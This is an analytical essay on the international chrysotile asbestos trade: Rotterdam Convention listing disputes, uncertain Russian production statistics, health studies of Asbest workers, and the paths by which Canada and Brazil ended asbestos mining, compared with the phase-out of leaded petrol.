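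Nobody is sure why the few earlier objectors, who had said that farmers had no other way to control quelea birds, dropped their opposition. Some delegates wondered whether fenthion production had stopped, leaving nobody with an interest to protect, but an experienced observer told Allan and colleagues that companies still made it and people still used it. The observer thought technical help from the secretariat, such as a recent online seminar on other ways to control the birds, might have persuaded the objectors.

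Like fenthion, the pesticides endosulfan and carbosulfan were listed after first being blocked. India and Pakistan opposed listing endosulfan in 2008. Delegates disagreed over how many parties to blame for the deadlock and settled on "a small number of parties", and Switzerland asked the report to note that this meant one. The conference listed endosulfan at its next meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 June 2011* (2011). Carbosulfan was listed in 2025 after four failed attempts.

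Governments did not agree to list the other eight chemicals on the 2025 agenda. One was chlorpyrifos, another pesticide. Four days earlier, governments meeting under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against long-lasting pollutants, had agreed to eliminate it. They allowed a long list of temporary exemptions for particular crops and pests, which probably made a worldwide ban easier to accept. Under the Rotterdam Convention, governments could only list it or not, and Russia objected to listing it.

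Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the successes and failures of 2025 to which countries were objecting. Countries that used fenthion and carbosulfan had blocked their listing before it succeeded, whereas producer countries were holding up almost all the other chemicals. This explanation doesn't fit the weedkiller paraquat, because the Latin American governments that blocked its listing had farmers who relied on it, and those governments cited food production.

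It fits chrysotile better, though not perfectly, because some of the objecting countries mainly buy the mineral. Good substitutes and help paying for them might persuade those countries to stop objecting. The same offer would be worth much less to Russia and Kazakhstan, which would lose sales whenever a customer switched.

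## Russia, Kazakhstan and their customers: the chrysotile trade today

Russia and Kazakhstan probably mine about two thirds of the world's chrysotile, and have repeatedly helped to keep it off the Rotterdam Convention's list. China and Brazil mine nearly all the rest. Most of the fibre goes into roofing sheets and water pipes in Asia. IBAS's *Global Asbestos Snapshot August 2025* (2025) lists India, China, Russia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan among the top users. The world used about 2 million tonnes in 2000 and probably about 1.2 million in 2025, but most of the fall came before 2015.

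### How much asbestos Russia mines

Statisticians disagree about Russia's output in 2024. In January 2025 Flanagan, writing for the US Geological Survey, estimated it at 600,000 tonnes. In February 2026 Flanagan lowered the estimate to 306,900 tonnes and put 2025 at 310,000. A month later the British Geological Survey still estimated 600,000 tonnes for 2024 in *World Mineral Production 2020–24* (Idoine, Raycraft and colleagues, 2026).

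| Output in 2024 (tonnes) | Flanagan, January 2025 | Flanagan, February 2026 | Idoine and colleagues, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 600,000 | 306,900 | 600,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 210,000 | 225,700 | 225,700 |
| China | 200,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Brazil | 160,000 | 166,890 | 190,000 |
| World | 1,200,000 | 949,000 | 1,200,000 |

The lower Russian figure is probably wrong, since it would mean that the largest producer had halved its output in a year. In *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, Kazan-Allen (May 2026) quoted an unnamed "informed source" who called the low world total "a bit of a mirage" and wrote that newer data showed Russia producing at typical levels. The source described the data as something "we've since received", which suggests someone who compiles such statistics, but nobody can check an anonymous statement.

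Other evidence also suggests that Russia's supply did not halve. Cbonds, a financial data service, lists Russian chrysotile output of 55,062 tonnes, dated 30 June 2025. It doesn't give the period, but its coal figure for the same date, 34 million tonnes, is close to a twelfth of what Russia mines in a year, so both figures almost certainly cover one month. Twelve such months would yield about 660,000 tonnes, though June may not be typical. Importing countries paid a steady $480 to $500 a tonne for Russian fibre between 2022 and 2025, and they would probably have paid more if half the supply had disappeared.

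Two other publications add little. *World Mining Data 2026* (Reichl and Schatz, 2026) puts world output in 2024 at 41 per cent below its 2000 level, which fits a total of about 1.2 million tonnes, but it draws on the American and British surveys and so is not an independent count. USGS's *Russia* gives the country's share of world output in 2024 as 32 per cent, which is the low Russian figure divided by the low world total.

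No revised official figure seems to be public. A correction would normally appear in the tables of the USGS yearbook, but the agency has paused posting them, according to its *Asbestos Statistics and Information*. Russia has published no trade figures for individual minerals since 2022. The number may be low because it left out one of Russia's two producers, each of which accounts for roughly half of the country's output, but this is a guess.

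An error in the estimate of Russian output also distorts the consumption figures, because statisticians usually estimate a producing country's use by subtracting exports from production. USGS once lowered its production estimates for Russia and China, and apparent use in both countries fell by about as much, while exports barely changed, according to IBAS's *Dramatic Fall in Asbestos Production*.

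If Russia still mines about 600,000 tonnes a year, the world used about 1.2 million tonnes in 2025, not the 930,000 that Flanagan estimated. That would mean consumption has fallen by about 40 per cent since 2000, instead of nearly 55 per cent, and has levelled off. Before the revision, Flanagan put world use at 1.1 to 1.4 million tonnes in every year from 2015 to 2024 and expected it to stay in that range.

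### Asbest, Zhitikara and the companies that mine there

Three companies mine all the chrysotile in Russia and Kazakhstan. Kazan-Allen's *Crisis for Russia's Asbestos Producers?* quotes Russian estimates of their shares of world output in 2023: 28 per cent for Orenburg Minerals, 20 per cent for Kostanay Minerals and 19 per cent for Uralasbest. Those shares equal about 350,000, 250,000 and 240,000 tonnes respectively. The estimates are rough. IBAS's *Behind the Asbestos Curtain* (2021) put Uralasbest's output at 450,000 tonnes a year, so either its output had nearly halved by 2023 or one of the figures is wrong.

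Uralasbest is based in Asbest, a town in the Urals named after the mineral, where mining and milling began in 1896. Its open pit is the largest working chrysotile mine in the world. Orenburg Minerals works a deposit near the Kazakh border, and Kostanay Minerals mines chrysotile at Zhitikara, in northern Kazakhstan. Journalists at the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative organisation, had difficulty finding out who owned Orenburg Minerals and Kostanay Minerals.

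These companies depend on foreign buyers because Russian consumption of chrysotile fell from about 650,000 tonnes in 1995 to about 110,000 in 2023. If Russia mined 600,000 tonnes that year, it had about 490,000 left to export, worth about $240 million at $490 a tonne.

Chrysotile brings in about 0.05 per cent of Russia's earnings from goods exports, which totalled $434 billion in 2024. Losing the trade would barely affect the national economy, but it would hurt the town of Asbest. On 10 March 2025 Uralasbest announced a three-day week to save on wages, according to *Ongoing Crisis in Russian Asbestos Monotown?* (Kazan-Allen, 2025). Employees already on the minimum wage told reporters that they could lose another 30 per cent of their income, and many considered quitting. The company dropped the plan within days. Later that month its board said the company would pay no dividend for 2024 and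 would look for new markets.

The industry has been trying for years to depend less on chrysotile. In Interfax-Kazakhstan's *We Are Diversifying Our Production* (2018), the technical director of Kostanay Minerals describes plans for other products, but also for more output. The company mined 108,000 tonnes in the first half of 2018, and Kazakhstan still produced 225,700 tonnes in 2024. Punenkov and Kozlov write in *Production of mineral wool from by-products of chrysotile ore mining* (2024) that the Russian industry has successfully diversified and found new markets. Punenkov, Uralasbest's chief technologist, was gloomier in an article he co-wrote that October, which listed sanctions, falling demand, rival materials and forty years of campaigning against asbestos among the industry's risks. The attempted three-day week five months later suggests that the October article was more accurate.

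### The argument for controlled use

The International Chrysotile Association, the industry's worldwide lobby group, promotes "controlled use", the position that people can work with chrysotile safely if they keep the dust down. This position does not require anyone to believe that the fibre is harmless, and it is a much better argument than the Russian delegation's claim at the 2025 treaty conference that there was no evidence of harm.

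Chrysotile differs chemically and physically from other types of asbestos. Its supporters argue that the lungs clear it faster, and that many of the worst disasters involved other types, or far more dust than a modern factory allows. In a roofing sheet, cement holds the fibres in place. If the danger depends on how much dust a worker breathes, strict limits could reduce deaths to almost none. A ban would then take a cheap roof away from poor families and save few lives.

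The modelling study *Comparison of various methodological approaches to model asbestos thresholds for mesothelioma* uses six groups of chrysotile workers, including those in Asbest, to look for a level of exposure below which the fibre would not cause mesothelioma. The researchers left out textile workers, who had a significantly higher risk at the same measured exposure, partly because they may also have breathed other types of asbestos. That is a reasonable ground, but the exclusion means that any threshold they find does not cover everyone who works with chrysotile.

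### What happened to the workers of Asbest

The largest test of the argument comes from Asbest. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of WHO, and the Izmerov institute, a Russian state body for occupational health, studied 30,445 people who had worked for Uralasbest for at least a year between 1975 and 2010. From 1976 to 2015, 11,110 of them died. The researchers estimated how much dust each person had breathed from company job records and more than 90,000 dust measurements taken in the mine and mills.

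In 2024, Schüz and colleagues published the main results, which compare workers with one another. Men in the group exposed to the most dust were 1.4 times as likely to die of lung cancer as men in the group exposed to the least. Deaths from mesothelioma were more common at total exposures of 40 fibre-years or more, equivalent to working for 40 years in air with one fibre per cubic centimetre, or for 20 years in air with two.

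A second paper compares the workers with other people in the surrounding region. Olsson, Schüz and colleagues (2025), in *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, use the standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = deaths among the workers ÷ deaths expected at the region's rates

Between 1980 and 2015, 556 of the men died of lung cancer, which was 1.20 times the number expected from the death rate among other men of the same age. About 460 deaths would have been normal, so about 90 were extra. The ratio rose with the amount of dust.

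| Total dust breathed by men (mg/m³ × years) | Lung cancer deaths | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 89 | 1.02 | 0.82–1.25 |
| 20 to 65 | 155 | 1.11 | 0.94–1.30 |
| 65 to 150 | 209 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |
| Over 150 | 108 | 1.30 | 1.07–1.57 |

Supporters of controlled use can cite some of this evidence. Men who breathed the least dust died of lung cancer about as often as their neighbours. At the 1991 American workplace limit of 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre, a worker would take 200 years to reach 40 fibre-years.

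But the study can't show that low exposure is safe. Mesothelioma is rare. An earlier count, in *Occupational cohort study of current and former workers exposed to chrysotile*, found only ten deaths from it among 2,373 cancer deaths, so a small increase at low doses would be almost impossible to detect. Many of the workers also died too young for a slow disease to appear, and the men who died of cancer were 64 on average.

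The comparison with the region probably makes the work look safer than it was. Uralasbest hired healthy people and gave them regular medical checks, and the men's overall death rate was 14 per cent lower than the region's. Olsson and colleagues make a rough correction by dividing the ratio for lung cancer by the ratio for all deaths, which raises it from 1.20 to 1.39. However, if the men smoked more than their neighbours, tobacco caused some of the extra lung cancer. In a 2017 survey, 66 per cent of the company's men smoked. Smoking is less likely to explain why the risk rose with dust exposure.

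Olsson and colleagues think better dust control may have saved lives. Among men hired before 1975 who stayed at least 15 years, those in the dusty mills were 1.39 times as likely to die of lung cancer as miners. Among men hired later, they found no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because the ratio for long-serving mill workers hired after 1974 was 1.43, and only four of them had died of lung cancer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.39 to 3.66.

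Critics have questioned the study's independence since its early years, because some researchers at the Izmerov institute have supported controlled use. The exposure estimates also depend on the company's own records, and Russian confidentiality law prevents the researchers from publishing the raw data. However, IARC's ethics committee and an independent advisory board monitored the work, and an IARC physician coded the causes of death. Any bias in the industry's favour would have made chrysotile look safer, so the study's findings of harm are more convincing than its findings of no harm. Russian diplomats say there is no evidence of harm, although a Russian state institute has in effect endorsed this evidence.

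Studies of chrysotile workers elsewhere have produced very different results. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* (Wang, Yano and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,539 men for 26 years and found them 4.69 times as likely to die of lung cancer as other men. The ratio for an Italian chrysotile mine was 1.14, with a margin of error that includes no effect. Differences in dust, smoking and record-keeping may explain some of this range. *The incidence of malignancies in asbestosis with chrysotile exposure* reports lung cancer at almost 17 times the normal rate, but all its subjects already had asbestosis. They must have breathed a great deal of dust, so the figure reflects the risk when dust controls fail.

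### From the mine to the roof

Even if Uralasbest now controls its dust well, most people who handle chrysotile work elsewhere. The company has engineers, a laboratory, decades of measurements and a medical service. A village roofer sawing an asbestos-cement sheet usually has none of these, and neither do householders breaking up an old roof or their neighbours.

At 12 fibres per cubic centimetre, the American limit in 1971, a full-time worker would reach a dose of 40 fibre-years in a little over three years. Cutting a sheet dry with a power saw can fill the air with dust. A worker's exposure depends on whether they wet the sheet, use a saw with an extractor and wear a good mask. Each of these precautions takes time or money, and an inspector is unlikely to visit a building site that lasts two days.

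Controlled use might work in a small number of enclosed plants whose owners can be made to follow rules, as it apparently did in the American chlorine industry. It is unrealistic for cheap roofing, which uses most of the world's chrysotile, because a mining company in the Urals cannot supervise millions of roofs in Asia for the fifty years they may last.

Russia is more careful with chrysotile at home than its diplomacy suggests. According to IBAS, a Russian health standard recognises it as a workplace hazard, and builders used none for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

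### Why India keeps buying

India is Russia's biggest customer for asbestos. It stopped granting new leases for asbestos mines in the 1980s and does not appear among the world's producers today, but it still lets factories import the fibre and make it into roofing sheets. The government has protected Indians from the dangers of mining chrysotile, but not from the dangers of cutting it.

Price is the main reason customers still buy chrysotile. If a roofing sheet weighs 12 kilograms per square metre and is one-tenth asbestos, a 40-square-metre roof contains 48 kilograms of fibre, which costs about $24 at the Russian price of $500 a tonne. A substitute that cost twice as much for the same strength would add another $24. These are round numbers for illustration, and a factory would also have to pay for changes to its process. Steel sheets need no fibre, but they can cost more and make a house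 hotter.

An extra $24 is little compared with the cost of treating one cancer, but the family pays it now, and the cancer may come thirty years later to a roofer they have never met. Sheet makers also have an incentive to keep using asbestos, since a firm that switches first must charge more than its competitors. A national ban would solve that problem by making them all switch at once.

India has taken only a small step towards a ban. On 28 March 2025 the education ministry announced a ban on asbestos in two groups of schools run by the central government. Kazan-Allen took this as a sign that India was "actively phasing out asbestos". This overstates the change, because the ban does not cover houses, farms or factories. A few weeks later India again opposed listing chrysotile.

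India is harder to persuade to give up chrysotile than an importer that only wants cheap roofs, because it has its own sheet factories, whose owners and workers would lose from a sudden ban. With help to convert, these factories could survive a switch to another fibre, but Russia would lose its largest market.

### Vietnam's missed deadline

Vietnam's government planned to end the use of chrysotile in roofing by 2023. Two years later the fibre was still widely used there, especially in roofs, according to *Controlled business of white asbestos in Vietnam* (Nguyen, Trinh and Pham, 2025). The three, who work at a research institute of the trade ministry, acknowledge a global consensus that chrysotile is dangerous, yet their article is about a "controlled business" in it and cooperation with Russia.

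Vietnam is not known to have opposed listing chrysotile since 2013, but its factories can still buy all the fibre they want.

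## Canada and Brazil: how two exporting countries turned against chrysotile

Vietnam's factories can keep using chrysotile only while another country exports it, and Canada and Brazil, which supplied Asia for decades, have turned against the trade. Canada's last mines stopped operating in 2011, and the federal government banned asbestos in 2018. Brazil's Supreme Court banned it in 2017, but the state of Goiás then passed a law letting the country's only working mine keep exporting. The court struck down that law on 18 September 2026.

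### Why Canada defended a mineral it hardly used

Canada began mining chrysotile in southern Quebec in the late 1870s and still produced more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year in the 1970s. By 2010 output had fallen to about 100,000 tonnes, nearly all of it exported. Canadians had largely stopped building with asbestos, and contractors were removing it from the Parliament buildings in Ottawa.

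The few hundred remaining jobs, in the small towns of Thetford Mines and Asbestos, mattered a lot politically. A 1949 strike by about 5,000 asbestos miners, partly over dust, is a landmark in Quebec's history. The provincial government bought into the industry around 1980, just as demand was collapsing. Quebec held referendums on independence in 1980 and 1995, and federal politicians did not want to be blamed for closing one of the province's industries. Christian Paradis, who became federal industry minister in 2011, represented Thetford Mines in Parliament.

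Public money helped pay for the industry's lobbying. The Asbestos Institute, later renamed the Chrysotile Institute, opened in 1984 with funds from mining companies and the federal and Quebec governments, and promoted controlled use in Canada and abroad. In the institute's later years the federal grant was only C$250,000 a year, but it signalled to officials in Asia and Latin America that Canada supported the product. Clément Godbout, who chaired the institute, had earlier led Quebec's largest union federation.

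Canada also used trade law against France, which had banned asbestos from January 1997. With Brazil's support, it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that controlled use would have protected French workers well enough. A Canadian victory would have discouraged other importing countries from banning asbestos, and the poorer ones could hardly have afforded to defend a ban. In March 2001 the WTO's appeal judges ruled for France. They accepted that a country may decide to stop a health risk completely, and doubted that controlled use could do this on building sites or in people's homes.

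Canada's opposition to listing chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention was hard to reconcile with its own argument that people can work safely with chrysotile if they handle it carefully. If so, buyers need to know how to handle it, and a listing would have helped to tell them. Officials at Health Canada, the federal health department, made this point in 2006 and preferred a listing, according to government papers released in 2011. The government opposed it anyway. Prime Minister Stephen Harper, campaigning in the town of Asbestos in April 2011, said he would not put a Canadian industry at a disadvantage in countries where its product was legal.

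### The end of Canadian mining

By November 2011 both remaining mining operations were idle, and Canada was producing no asbestos for the first time in about 130 years. The company at Thetford Mines was in financial trouble and could no longer easily reach its ore. The Jeffrey mine, in the town of Asbestos, needed money to continue underground.

In June 2012 Quebec's Liberal government tried to revive the industry by agreeing to lend C$58 million to investors who planned to reopen the Jeffrey mine and sell the fibre mainly in Asia. The opposition Parti Québécois promised to cancel the loan and won the election on 4 September. Ten days later Paradis announced that Canada would stop opposing the listing of chrysotile, because it made no sense to defend a product that Quebec would no longer mine. He also offered up to C$50 million to help the region attract other businesses.

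Doctors, the Canadian Cancer Society and victims' families had campaigned against the exports for years, and they helped make the loan embarrassing. But the order of events suggests that commercial failure mattered more. The federal government defended chrysotile while the mines were open and stopped within days of learning that they would stay closed. Reputation probably determined whether Quebec would rescue a failing industry, which is a much smaller decision than closing a profitable one.

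Canada took another six years to ban asbestos nationally and kept importing asbestos brake pads in the meantime. The *Prohibition of Asbestos and Products Containing Asbestos Regulations* took effect on 30 December 2018. They allow asbestos in existing chlorine plants until the end of 2029 and do not cover the huge heaps of mining waste around the Quebec towns. Companies hope to extract magnesium from this waste. In 2020 the people of Asbestos voted to rename their town Val-des-Sources.

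### How Brazil's Supreme Court came to ban asbestos

Brazil's mine was still operating when the courts turned against it. A federal law of 1995 banned the other types of asbestos but let companies mine, sell and use chrysotile, subject to exposure limits, inspections and yearly reports to the health service. Some states wanted to go further, but in 2003 the Supreme Court struck down bans in Mato Grosso do Sul and São Paulo because they contradicted the federal law.

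States tried again with new bans, and a union body, the National Confederation of Industrial Workers, challenged them, arguing that they threatened jobs. *Workers' rights in the context of the 'UNsafe and Uncontrolled' use*, a legal history published in 2025, describes how the Brazilian Association of People Exposed to Asbestos (ABREA), founded in 1995, gave the court evidence about the disease and helped former workers sue for compensation. It also describes how labour prosecutors, the public lawyers who enforce workers' rights, supported state bans, and how their national association joined labour judges in challenging the 1995 law.

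The court issued its first rulings on 24 August 2017. Nine of the eleven judges took part in the case about the federal law, and ADAO (2017), an American campaign group, reported that they voted five to four against it. That was one vote short of the six needed to strike it down. But on the same day the court upheld São Paulo's new ban, partly because it found the federal permission for chrysotile unconstitutional. On 29 November it made that finding binding on the whole country.

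Moraes (2025), one of the judges, summarises the reasoning in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.200 Goiás*, his vote in the later case about exports. The majority held that the 1995 law had become unconstitutional. Controlled use had seemed possible when Congress passed it, but since then health authorities had come to agree that nobody could use chrysotile safely in practice, manufacturers had found substitutes, and Congress had failed to update the law. The summary of the federal case also cites the WTO's decision that countries may ban asbestos imports, so the lawsuit Canada brought to protect its exports later helped opponents of chrysotile in Brazil.

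Moraes himself had voted to keep the federal law in 2017. He thought Congress had weighed the dangers and was entitled to allow chrysotile under strict conditions rather than ban it.

### Selling abroad what Brazilians may not use

The court did not publish the rulings that made chrysotile illegal until February 2019. The mine, near Minaçu in Goiás, suspended work that year, according to O Popular's *Decreto libera extração de amianto em Goiás*. It belongs to Sama, a subsidiary of the Brazilian building-materials company Eternit.

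In July 2019 Goiás passed a law allowing companies to mine and process chrysotile "exclusively for export". The law was to last for as long as there was ore to dig. The labour prosecutors' association challenged it in the Supreme Court three days after it passed.

Eternit first said it would process only ore it had already mined, which would yield about 24,000 tonnes of fibre, according to a statement quoted in Crusoé's *Mesmo com proibição do STF, indústria anuncia exploração de amianto*. It said the work was temporary and did not mean a return to mining. Within a year Sama had announced new digging, as Brasil de Fato reported. By 2024 it was exporting almost seven times those 24,000 tonnes every year.

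The main buyers were India, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Thailand. Pooja Gupta, who coordinates an Indian campaign against asbestos, told Brasil de Fato that Eternit's conduct was "inhumane". Budó's *One hundred years of denialism* calls Brazil's ban "virtual" because it exposed people elsewhere to the fibre instead. That description is fair for the roofers and factory workers who handled the exports, though the ban did end legal sales inside Brazil.

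Exporters can reply that the importing countries allow chrysotile and would buy it elsewhere if Brazil stopped. This is probably largely true, since Russia's Uralasbest was looking for new markets in 2025. It would limit how much good a ban could do, but it doesn't make the fibre any safer for the people who handle it. Moraes rejected the distinction between use at home and use abroad, writing that even if the mining harmed nobody in Goiás, it would harm people elsewhere.

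### Seven years without a final decision

A court stopped work at the mine for 16 days in 2021, according to Teixeira, who reported from Minaçu for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In 2022 a higher court ordered the mine to stop. In January 2023 Moraes, who was in charge of the Supreme Court case, suspended the proceedings against Sama and let mining continue.

Moraes had a procedural reason. Federal prosecutors had asked a local court to stop Sama, the only company the Goiás law applied to, so a ruling against Sama would in effect have cancelled the law. Only the Supreme Court can cancel a law for everyone, so Moraes treated this one as valid until the Court ruled.

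A month later the Supreme Court rejected appeals against the 2017 ban by seven votes to one (Kazan-Allen 2023, *Brazil Asbestos Ban Upheld!*). According to Moraes, this confirmed that the ban had no exceptions, even for exports. From February 2023, the court's view was that nobody in Brazil could lawfully mine chrysotile, but an order by one of its judges allowed Sama to do so. The order may have been procedurally correct, but it let Sama export for more than three and a half extra years.

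The court caused most of the delay. Six different judges halted the case between February 2023 and April 2026, most of them by asking for more time to study it (Kazan-Allen, 2026, *Here We Go Again?*). Brazilian judges can do this without giving a view on the outcome, and nothing in the final vote suggests that the main question was difficult.

Goiás used the time to plan a slower exit. A 2024 state law gave the industry up to five years to close and set out a procedure for limiting the damage to Minaçu. This was a concession, since the 2019 law had no end date, but it would have allowed mining until 2029, twelve years after the national ban.

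### What Minaçu stood to lose

Minaçu has about 27,000 people and exists because of asbestos. After prospectors found the deposit in 1962, Sama built the first houses, a hospital, a school and a police station, and paved the streets with material containing asbestos. Residents called the company the town's mother. In the 1970s and 1980s, so much white dust settled on houses and trees that older people remember it as snow, according to Agência Pública's *Brazil’s last asbestos miners are switching to rare earth minerals* (2025). Asbestos appears on the town's coat of arms.

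"If Sama stops, the town stops," Joaquim de Souza, who lives beside the mine's waste heap, told Teixeira. When the mine closed in 2019, Minaçu declared a state of calamity because of mass unemployment and a collapse in local trade. According to the 2025 legal history, bans did not cause the job losses that the industrial workers' confederation had warned about. That may be true of factories, which could switch to other fibres, but it was not true of Minaçu.

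Mining has benefited Minaçu less than the town's dependence on it suggests. Agência Pública cites government figures showing that 32 per cent of the town's families live in poverty, and a doctoral study which found that mining royalties between 2014 and 2020 did not reduce the need for welfare. Sama now employs only about 350 people. If its exports are worth about $90 million a year, as Kazan-Allen estimates, that is more than $250,000 per job, so most of the money evidently does not go to miners' wages.

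The harm falls mostly on people outside Brazil. Moraes quotes a 2018 study in which Furuya and colleagues estimated that every 20 tonnes of asbestos produced and used kills one person somewhere in the world. At that rate, the 167,000 tonnes exported in 2024 would eventually kill more than 8,000 people. The estimate is very rough because it reflects past decades, when people used more dangerous types of asbestos in dustier workplaces. But even at a tenth of that rate, one year's exports would kill more people than the mine employs. Closing the mine would not save all of them, because other exporters would replace some of the fibre.

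The town therefore has a much stronger case for help than for continued chrysotile mining. It also gained a new industry in 2024, when Serra Verde, a company controlled by an American investment fund, began mining rare earths near Minaçu. These metals are used in the strong magnets of electric cars and wind turbines, and China dominates their processing.

| | Sama's asbestos mine | Serra Verde's rare earth mine |
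|---|---|---|
| Local jobs | About 350 | About 350 |
| Output | About 172,000 tonnes predicted for 2026 | 479 tons shipped by February 2025, against a target of 5,000 a year |
| Main buyers | India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Thailand | China |

The figures come from Kazan-Allen and Agência Pública. The mayor, Carlos Alberto Leréia, expects the new mine to bring "enormous wealth". But families nearby told Agência Pública that two streams had turned muddy and reddish since digging began, and that cattle drinking from them had miscarried. The company did not answer the agency's questions about the water. Replacing one mine with another also leaves the town dependent on mining, with the same risk of a sudden closure.

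Rare earths were a commercial opportunity, and Serra Verde received its licence in 2019, long before the state agreed to close the asbestos mine. Moraes and his colleague Mendes (2025), in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.200 Goiás*, wanted help for the town and offered it time, but unlike the Canadian government they did not attach a sum of money.

### The ruling of September 2026

Moraes proposed that the court strike down the 2019 law but delay the ruling's effect by 12 months, so that Sama could close the mine safely, clean up the site and pay its workers what it owed them. He later extended the delay to 24 months. Mendes wanted five years, in line with the state's 2024 law, and said he would accept 24 months if he lost. Rosa Weber, who voted in 2023, wanted no delay.

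On 18 September 2026 the court unanimously struck down the law. *STF anula lei de Goiás que autorizava extração de amianto crisotila* (Levi, 2026) reposts the court's notice, which says that the proposal to delay the ruling's effect failed because it did not get eight votes. Brazilian law requires two thirds of the eleven judges to support such a delay, so the law fell at once. This voting rule worked against those who wanted to keep exporting, whereas the Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule helps them.

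Falling profits do not explain the ruling. *Christmas for Eternit in Brazil* (Kazan-Allen, 2024) reports that Eternit left court-supervised reorganisation in August 2024, after more than six years. The mine was still selling well. Labour prosecutors brought the case, and they and ABREA had spent years building the evidence behind the 2017 rulings. ABREA's founder, Fernanda Giannasi, called the decision a victory for the victims in *STF decide pelo fim do amianto no Brasil* (Malheiros, 2026). Unions were on both sides, as they had been in Canada, where miners' unions backed the industry.

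Two weeks before the ruling, Kazan-Allen suggested that the rare earth mine might make the judges more willing to decide, because Minaçu no longer depended on asbestos alone. This is plausible, but neither Moraes nor Mendes mentions rare earths in his vote. Concern for Brazil's reputation seems to have had little effect on the exports. Its diplomats spoke in favour of listing chrysotile in 2025 while Sama was shipping it to Asia.

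It is unclear whether the mine has closed. Malheiros wrote that asbestos production was coming to an end, and DOL's *STF determina fim da extração de amianto no Brasil e proíbe exportação* (2026) reported that the court had ended both mining and exports. Both describe the ruling, and there seems to be no public confirmation that Sama has stopped mining or exporting. Sama may also have fibre in stock, and it was willing to sell its stock after the last shutdown.

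No higher court can hear an appeal, but the losing side can ask the judges to clarify their decision. Opponents of the 2017 ban did this, and the court took until February 2023 to reject their requests. No such request seems to have been made public this time.

Sama might instead rely on the 2024 state law, which was not the subject of the case. Its argument would be weak, since the court has said that the national ban also covers exports. Moraes's order protecting the mine lasted only until the final judgment, so federal prosecutors can now return to the local court where they first tried to stop the mining.

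## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Leaded petrol and chrysotile were both cheap, useful and sold almost everywhere, and their harm took years to show. Leaded petrol disappeared from the roads without a worldwide treaty, while chrysotile is still on sale despite one.

### How uneven the two endings were

One measure of unevenness is the number of years from the first national ban until half of all countries had stopped, and then until the last one did. The United Nations has 193 member states, so the halfway point is the 97th country to stop.

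| | Leaded road petrol | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| First national ban | 1986 (Japan) | 1983 (Iceland, with exceptions) |
| Years until half of all countries | About 18 or 19 | Not reached after 43 |
| Years until the last country | 35 (Algeria, 2021) | Not reached |

The halfway date for petrol is an estimate. If 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, as UNEP says, about 76 did not. Another 21 had to switch to reach half. More than 40 African countries switched by early 2006, so the world probably passed the halfway point in 2004 or 2005.

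The June 2026 IBAS list of places that have banned asbestos has 74 entries, of which 70 are UN members. About a dozen of them adopted their bans between 2014 and 2024, according to Kazan-Allen's chronology. At that pace, half of all countries would have a ban by about 2050.

The petrol dates are uncertain. The LEAD Group, an Australian campaign organisation, found an older UNEP page that lists 82 countries as still using leaded petrol in 2002, which would put the halfway point before the UN campaign began. Our World in Data dates Japan's ban to 1986, but UNEP's *Progress in Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* (2002), a survey of governments, dates it to 1996 and Brazil's to 1989. The same survey lists Egypt as planning to finish by 2007, but three months later ITDP's *Africa Accelerates Switch to Unleaded Gasoline* (2003) called Egypt lead-free. The total of 35 years could be off by a few years,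 and the halfway date by more.

Counting bans also makes asbestos look more widespread than it is, because a country without a ban may use none. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) counts 90 countries that used asbestos in 1980 and 25 in 2013. Counting countries similarly overstates how widely leaded petrol was used. In early 2003, when most countries still sold it, 90 per cent of the world's petrol supply was already unleaded, according to ITDP.

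### Seven explanations and the cases that fit them worst

In the table, a dash marks a factor that seems to have mattered little or for which there is no good evidence.

| Case | Cost of the substitute | New technology that could not work with the old product | Suppliers | Owners of refineries or mines | Liability for harm | Organised victims | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States (illegal by 1996) | $608 million in 1986, by EPA's estimate | Catalytic converter | Several makers of TEL | Private | – | – | EPA rules, then an act of Congress |
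| Leaded petrol, sub-Saharan Africa (nearly all ended by 2006) | At most about 2 cents a litre | Catalytic converter, though many cars were old | Mainly Octel | Mixed; many countries had no refinery | – | – | Each government for itself |
| Leaded petrol, Algeria (ended 2021) | New refining capacity | Catalytic converter | Innospec | State | – | – | National government |
| Chrysotile, United States (banned 2024) | Up to about $425 million per chlorine plant | None | Foreign mines after 2002 | Private | Heavy | Yes | EPA rule, which courts can overturn |
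| Chrysotile, Canada (banned 2018) | Small, as few Canadians still used it | None | Two mining operations | Private, with public money | – | Yes | National government |
| Chrysotile, Brazil (banned 2017, exports 2026) | Low enough for factories to switch | None | One mine | Private | Lawsuits by former workers | Yes | Majority of Supreme Court judges |
| Chrysotile, India (continues) | Uncertain, perhaps tens of dollars a roof | None | Several exporting countries | No working mines; private sheet factories | – | Campaign groups | National government; one objection blocks a treaty listing |
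| Chrysotile, Russia and Kazakhstan (continues) | Falls on buyers, but the mines lose sales | None | Three companies | Companies, two with obscure owners | – | – | National governments; one objection blocks a treaty listing |

A cheap substitute helps explain why so many poor countries gave up leaded petrol quickly. Algeria fits this explanation badly. Replacing lead cost little per litre there too, but the refineries had to be converted first, and a substitute that is cheap on average can still be unaffordable for whoever has to pay upfront. Mongolia's short-lived asbestos ban failed for a similar reason. Damiran and Frank (2023), in *Mongolia*, report that the government had no national plan to promote substitutes when it announced the ban.

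Countries can give up chrysotile even when it is cheap. *Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America* attributes the region's slow progress to cheap fibre, demand from builders and industry lobbying. It lists Colombia among the region's largest users in 2013, yet Colombia banned asbestos in 2019.

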